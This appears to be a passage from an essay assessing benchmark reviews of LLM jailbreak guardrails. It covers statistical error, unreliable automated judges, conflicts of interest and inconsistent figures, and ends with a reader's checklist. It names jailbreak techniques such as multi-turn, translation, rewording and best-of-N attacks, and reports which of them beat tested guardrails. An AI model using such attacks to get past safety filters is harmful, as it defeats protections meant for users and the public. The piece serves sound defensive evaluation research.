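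The computation required rises steeply as the class of attacks grows. For a prompt of 100 tokens and $m = 20$, the number of checks is roughly as follows.

| What the attacker may add | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 2,000 |
| up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | more than $5 \times 10^{20}$ |

Harmless prompts are also more likely to be blocked, because a prompt has to pass every check. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, independently each time, it would block 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 86% after 2,000. The real increase is smaller because the shortened versions of a prompt resemble one another. Kumar and colleagues also trained their small classifier on shortened harmless prompts to reduce these mistakes. They offer faster methods that check only some of the shortened prompts, but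 these lose the guarantee.

The certificate covers only added tokens. If an attacker translates a request, rewords it or spreads it over a conversation, erasing tokens may not recover a prompt that the filter would flag. Translations and adaptive conversations were among the most successful attacks on guardrails in the reviews' tests. A similar guarantee against these attacks would require a precise description of every way to express the same request, which is much harder to write than a limit on length.

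## How much weight can the reviews bear?

The two benchmarks are good evidence that the guardrails they tested fail against some attacks, but poor evidence about which guardrail is best. Chance or a few misjudged answers can easily reverse the order of two guardrails whose scores differ by a point, but neither can plausibly explain why an attack beat one guardrail 64% of the time.

### Chance

If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of that share is

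$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of an attack success rate (ASR) is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. With 100 prompts and an ASR of 13%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 6% and 20%, which is two standard errors either side. Wang and colleagues used 100 prompts for six of their nine attacks, and 315, 600 and 1,000 for the other three.

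An average over nine attacks varies less than a single rate because some of the errors cancel. The table shows the combined results of applying the formula to each attack. The last column shows each configuration's distance from the leader divided by the standard error of that distance.

| Configuration on Llama-3 | Average ASR | Standard error (points) | Distance from leader (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
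| GuardReasoner (Pre) | 13.5% | 0.5 | |
| GuardReasoner (Post) | 14.1% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| WildGuard (Pre) | 14.3% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| SelfDefend (Intent) | 15.0% | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| WildGuard (Post) | 15.8% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| No guardrail | 23.7% | 0.9 | 9.5 |

A difference of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance, so the top five guardrails can't be ranked with confidence. All five clearly perform better than no guardrail.

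This calculation assumes that every measurement is independent, which isn't quite true. Most of the attacks sent the same prompts to every guardrail, so comparing the guardrails prompt by prompt would be more precise than the table suggests. But six of the attacks started from the same 100 harmful instructions, so an unusual set of instructions would distort the results of all six. Working out the net effect would require the results for individual prompts.

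The standard errors also apply only to these nine attacks. One of them succeeded against GuardReasoner 92% of the time, and none of the others succeeded more than 15% of the time. If the nine were a random sample of all attacks, the standard error of GuardReasoner's average would be about 10 percentage points instead of 0.5. They weren't a random sample, which makes it even harder to say how well the average describes other attacks.

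Xu and colleagues used 200 harmful goals, so each rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. Almost all the rates they report for their new set of goals are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the set had only 50 goals. The standard errors for that set would then be up to 7 points.

They also measured how much an attack's result changes when someone repeats it, which earlier benchmarks had ignored. They made ten attempts at each of 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of the outcomes, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The highest possible value is about 0.5, for an attack that works half the time. LLM-Adaptive, an optimisation-based attack, averaged 0.03, so it nearly always gave the same result on the same question. ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite the request, averaged 0.44. Repeating ReNeLLM on the same 200 goals would therefore shift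 its ASR by about 3 points ($0.44/\sqrt{200}$) by chance.

### The judge

Every ASR also depends on the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the top score of 5, so an answer that scored 4 counted as a failure even if it contained a good deal of harmful content.

Xu and colleagues compared seven automated judges with people on 300 labelled questions. The best judge, which combines several language-model agents, gave an attack success rate that differed from people's by 0.34 percentage points. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points, and a language model that gives a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66. The judges tended to go wrong when an answer opened with a compliant phrase such as "sure", or when the harmful content was part of a story.

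These figures understate how often judges make mistakes, because opposite mistakes cancel out. If a judge wrongly marks 30 answers as harmful and another 30 as harmless, it has misjudged 60 answers, but the attack success rate is still correct.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on difficult cases. They sent 660 jailbreak prompts to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, discarded the outright refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, clear and on topic, and 73 of the 330 (22%) met that standard. They then ran eight existing judges on the same answers, along with their own judge, which first removes material irrelevant to the original question.

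A judge's precision is the share of its "success" verdicts that are right, and its recall is the share of real successes that it finds. Together they determine the ASR it would report:

$$\text{reported ASR} = \text{true ASR} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The table gives the result for several judges, each named after the attack or benchmark that uses it.

| Judge | Accuracy | ASR it would report (true value 22%) |
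|---|---|---|
| I-FSJ | 78% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 81% | 8% |
| JailMeter | 97% | 22% |
| HarmBench | 80% | 34% |
| CodeAttack | 75% | 35% |
| PastTense | 69% | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29% | 92% |

Researchers could therefore have reported almost any ASR for the same 330 answers. Accuracy is a poor guide to which judge to trust. I-FSJ's judge reached 78% without detecting a single success, the same score a program would get by always answering "failed", and only three of the eight existing judges scored higher.

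Like the judge in Wang and colleagues' tests, CodeAttack's judge scores answers from 1 to 5. More than half of its "success" verdicts were wrong. That error rate may not apply to Wang and colleagues' tests, because they used the larger GPT-4o and the strictest threshold.

The judges may also be better than these results suggest. Huang and colleagues removed the refusals, which are easy to judge. If the other 330 answers were all refusals and CodeAttack's judge recognised every one, its error in the ASR would shrink from about 13 percentage points to 6. Some of the judges were built to measure something else, such as whether an answer breaks a company's usage policy, which an incomplete answer may well do. JailMeter's 97% comes from its developers' own test, which used their definition of success.

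If a judge inflated every guardrail's ASR by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. The trouble is that judges seem to favour some attacks over others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the attack with the highest reported ASR was best-of-N, which tries many variations of a prompt and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. After multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, best-of-N had the lowest ASR of all. (This correction ignores successes that the judge missed, so it can overshoot.)

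*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first. If half of a judge's flags are right and its mistakes are independent, one flagged answer gives a 50% chance of a real success, and three give a $1 - 0.5^3$, or about 88%, chance of at least one. Mistakes about similar answers are probably not independent, so the real gain is smaller.

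Xu and colleagues took more care than most by adding Llama Guard as a second judge and having people settle disagreements, but this method misses any error that both judges make. Llama Guard was also one of the five defences tested. This overlap is awkward, although Llama Guard checked prompts as a defence and answers as a judge.

### Old models and weak attackers

Both groups tested defences only on small models from 2023 and 2024. How much that matters depends on the result.

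A guardrail that reads only prompts has the same pass guardrail rate (PGR) on a fixed set of prompts whichever model it protects. GuardReasoner let through 35% of the Bengali jailbreak prompts, and would let through the same ones if it protected a newer model. The attack success rate (ASR), however, depends on the model. LLM-Adaptive succeeded 97% of the time against Llama-3 without an added defence, but never against o1-mini and only 5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A guardrail that blocks this attack therefore helps Llama-3 a great deal and hardly helps the other two.

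Attack prompts written for one model don't work reliably on another either. When Xu and colleagues tested this, the average success rate ranged from 4% to 43%, depending on the attack. Some attacks worked better on the second model than on the first, probably because the first had stronger safety training.

Huang and colleagues found that attack success rates mostly fell with newer models, but also that small models sometimes resisted an attack because they couldn't follow its complicated instructions. A larger model can follow them, and its answer is more useful to the attacker. Results from a model with 8 billion parameters may therefore understate the risk from some attacks.

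The models used to write the attacks are dated too. X-Teaming, the adaptive multi-turn attack that beat every guardrail in Wang and colleagues' tests, used Qwen2.5-32B to write its messages, and two other attacks used Vicuna-13b and GPT-3.5. Attackers in late 2026 have much stronger models to choose from, so a guardrail that held in 2025 may not hold now. The failures in the reviews are better evidence about guardrails today, because a guardrail that failed against the older models and hasn't changed since will still fail.

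### Reviews that use the same material

Two reviews that agree would be strong confirmation if they had nothing in common. The two benchmarks have quite a lot in common.

| | Wang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models protected | Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13b | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B |
| Attacks in both | DrAttack, MultiJail, ActorAttack | DrAttack, MultiJail, ActorBreaker (a later name for ActorAttack) |
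| Closely related attacks | LLM-Fuzzer, TAP | GPTFuzzer, PAIR |
| Guardrail in both | Llama Guard | Llama Guard |
| Main judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Source of harmful goals | JailbreakBench for six attacks | HarmBench for the main tests |

The same four researchers developed LLM-Fuzzer and GPTFuzzer, and both attacks alter human-written templates. TAP refines PAIR. Five of Wang and colleagues' nine attacks therefore match or closely resemble an attack in the other benchmark.

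If GPT-4o consistently misjudges some kind of answer, both groups will make the same mistake, and their agreement will prove nothing about it. In the simplest model, where the errors of any two studies have correlation $\rho$, $n$ studies are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With two studies and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.3. Nobody has measured the correlation here, so the example only shows how quickly agreement loses value.

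The other reviews add less than one would expect from their number because they draw on the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues include both among the works they reviewed. Huang and colleagues, who checked the field's judges, took their five types of jailbreak from one of the benchmarks, by Wang and colleagues.

The agreement is still some evidence, because the two groups used different multi-turn attacks to beat every defence they tested, and Llama Guard was the only defence they had in common. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one attack or one group's software. But both groups left out Anthropic's classifiers and other private systems, so their agreement isn't evidence about those.

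### Researchers with something at stake

The SoK by Wang and colleagues compared nine guardrails. Five of its six authors also developed one of them, SelfDefend, which they describe as giving "robust protection with minimal delay". One of SelfDefend's two versions came third of the 13 configurations on the SoK's composite score, almost level with second place.

There is no sign that the reviewers bent the results. They report that the other version of SelfDefend had the highest false positive rate (FPR) in the study, at 22.1% on harmless prompts that look harmful. But people who test their own method have advantages even when they are honest. They know which settings suit it, notice when it malfunctions, and may choose measures that reflect the goals they designed it for. SelfDefend's developers wanted a guardrail with little delay, and delay is one of the five measures in the composite score.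 Readers can reasonably trust the comparison between the other eight guardrails more than SelfDefend's ranking against them.

Publication can also distort the evidence, because a new attack that succeeds 80% of the time is usually published over one that succeeds 8% of the time. Suppose 20 teams each test an attack with a true success rate of 50% on 100 prompts, and only the team with the best result publishes. The published rate will be about 59% on average, even though every team measured honestly. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that some attacks did much worse in their tests than in the papers that introduced them. But they attribute the gap to these attacks rewriting the request so much that the model answers a different question, which a lenient judge still counts as a success.

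Reviewers who draw their attacks from published papers therefore get an unusually strong set, which makes a guardrail's average ASR higher than it would be with ordinary users. This doesn't weaken the claim that a guardrail isn't universal, because one successful attack is enough to show that. The same pressure favours low ASRs in defence papers, which is a good reason to prefer a benchmark's figures to those of a guardrail's developers.

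### Slips in the numbers

The version of Xu and colleagues' paper accepted by the 2026 symposium contains several inconsistencies. The main text gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average attack success rate of about 17%, but the results give 23.2%. The main text also refers to 11 attacks, but the results cover 13. The introduction mentions four judges, but an appendix describes seven. One passage requires the judge to compare the answer with the original harmful request, but another defines the attack success rate using the altered prompt.

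Those slips are mostly harmless, but some of the paper's data also conflict. It reports results for Mistral on HarmBench twice, and ten of the 13 rates differ. One attack's success rate is 23% in one table and 46% in the other, while another's is 73% in the first and 48% in the second. With 200 goals, chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large. Nine of Claude's 13 rates also differ.

The averages are much more consistent. Claude's is 23.2% in one table and 22.8% in the other, and Mistral's is 62% and 64%. On the new goals, however, the gap between the two older and the two newer models is 36 points according to the paper and about 32 according to a second table. Both figures support the conclusion that the newer models are harder to jailbreak, but the rate for any one attack on one model deserves little trust.

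In Wang and colleagues' results, SmoothLLM, which alters prompts at random, appears to make Llama-3 less safe only because one attack, ActorAttack, raises the average ASR. Over the other eight attacks, the average is slightly lower with SmoothLLM (23.0%) than without it (23.8%).

With SmoothLLM, ActorAttack's ASR and PGR are both 89.3%. If both figures are right, every answer that SmoothLLM let through got the judge's top score for harm. For MultiJail, SmoothLLM let through 57.5% of the prompts, and only 3.2% led to a harmful answer. Someone may have entered ActorAttack's PGR in place of its ASR. Until another team repeats the test, it isn't safe to conclude that SmoothLLM makes a model easier to jailbreak.

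### What testing nine guardrails can prove

A test can refute the claim that a particular guardrail is universal. If a universal guardrail must keep the ASR at or below 5% for every attack, none of the defences tested against X-Teaming on Llama-3 qualifies. The lowest ASR was 64%, with Gradient Cuff, and the standard error of 4.8 points is too small for chance to explain the gap. Even if only 46% of the judge's "success" verdicts were right, as for CodeAttack's judge on the hard cases, the ASR would still be 29%. The judge would have to be wrong about 92% of the successes it reported to bring the ASR down to 5%. For ActorBreaker, the lowest ASR for any defence in Xu and colleagues' tests was 26%, so the judge would have to be wrong about 81% of reported successes.

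The question is therefore settled for the tested guardrails on the tested models. Extending the result to all existing guardrails takes a further assumption. Wang and colleagues list 45 guardrails and tested nine. If 11 of the 45 were universal, a random draw of nine would miss all 11 about 6% of the time. So even if nine randomly drawn guardrails had all failed, we could not rule out, at the usual 5% standard, that 11 of the 36 untested ones are universal. Wang and colleagues chose popular guardrails instead of drawing at random, and the untested ones include systems that their developers put through much tougher tests.

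Some of those 36 surely share the weaknesses of the nine. For example, any guardrail that reads one message at a time has trouble with a request spread over a conversation. This argument from how guardrails work supports a general claim better than the count of failures does, but it doesn't apply to a guardrail that works differently.

Generalising from existing guardrails to all possible ones is harder still. If the class of attacks is unlimited, experiments alone can't settle whether every possible guardrail has some attack that beats it. However many guardrails fail, an untested one might withstand every attack. A guardrail that passes a test doesn't refute the claim either, because any test includes only some of the possible attacks. For a narrow class of attacks, a proof can settle the question, as Kumar and colleagues showed for short strings added to the end of a prompt.

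### A checklist for reading a review

- How did the reviewers find and choose their guardrails, and which well-known ones are missing?
- How many prompts does each rate rest on? With 100 prompts, ignore gaps of less than about 10 points between two guardrails unless the review compares them prompt by prompt.
- Who judged the answers, what counted as harmful, and how often did people agree with the judge on the same kind of attack?
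- Does the review give the ASR for each attack, or only an average or composite score?
- Did any of the attacks adapt to the guardrail, and how many attempts did they get?
- What was the FPR at the same settings, and did the harmless prompts include some that look dangerous?
- How old are the protected models, the guardrails and the models that wrote the attacks?
- Did any of the reviewers develop a guardrail or a judge in the comparison?
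- Do the figures in the text match the tables, and does the main conclusion depend on a single number?
- Does the conclusion cover only the guardrails in the test, all existing guardrails or all possible ones, and what supports the wider claim?
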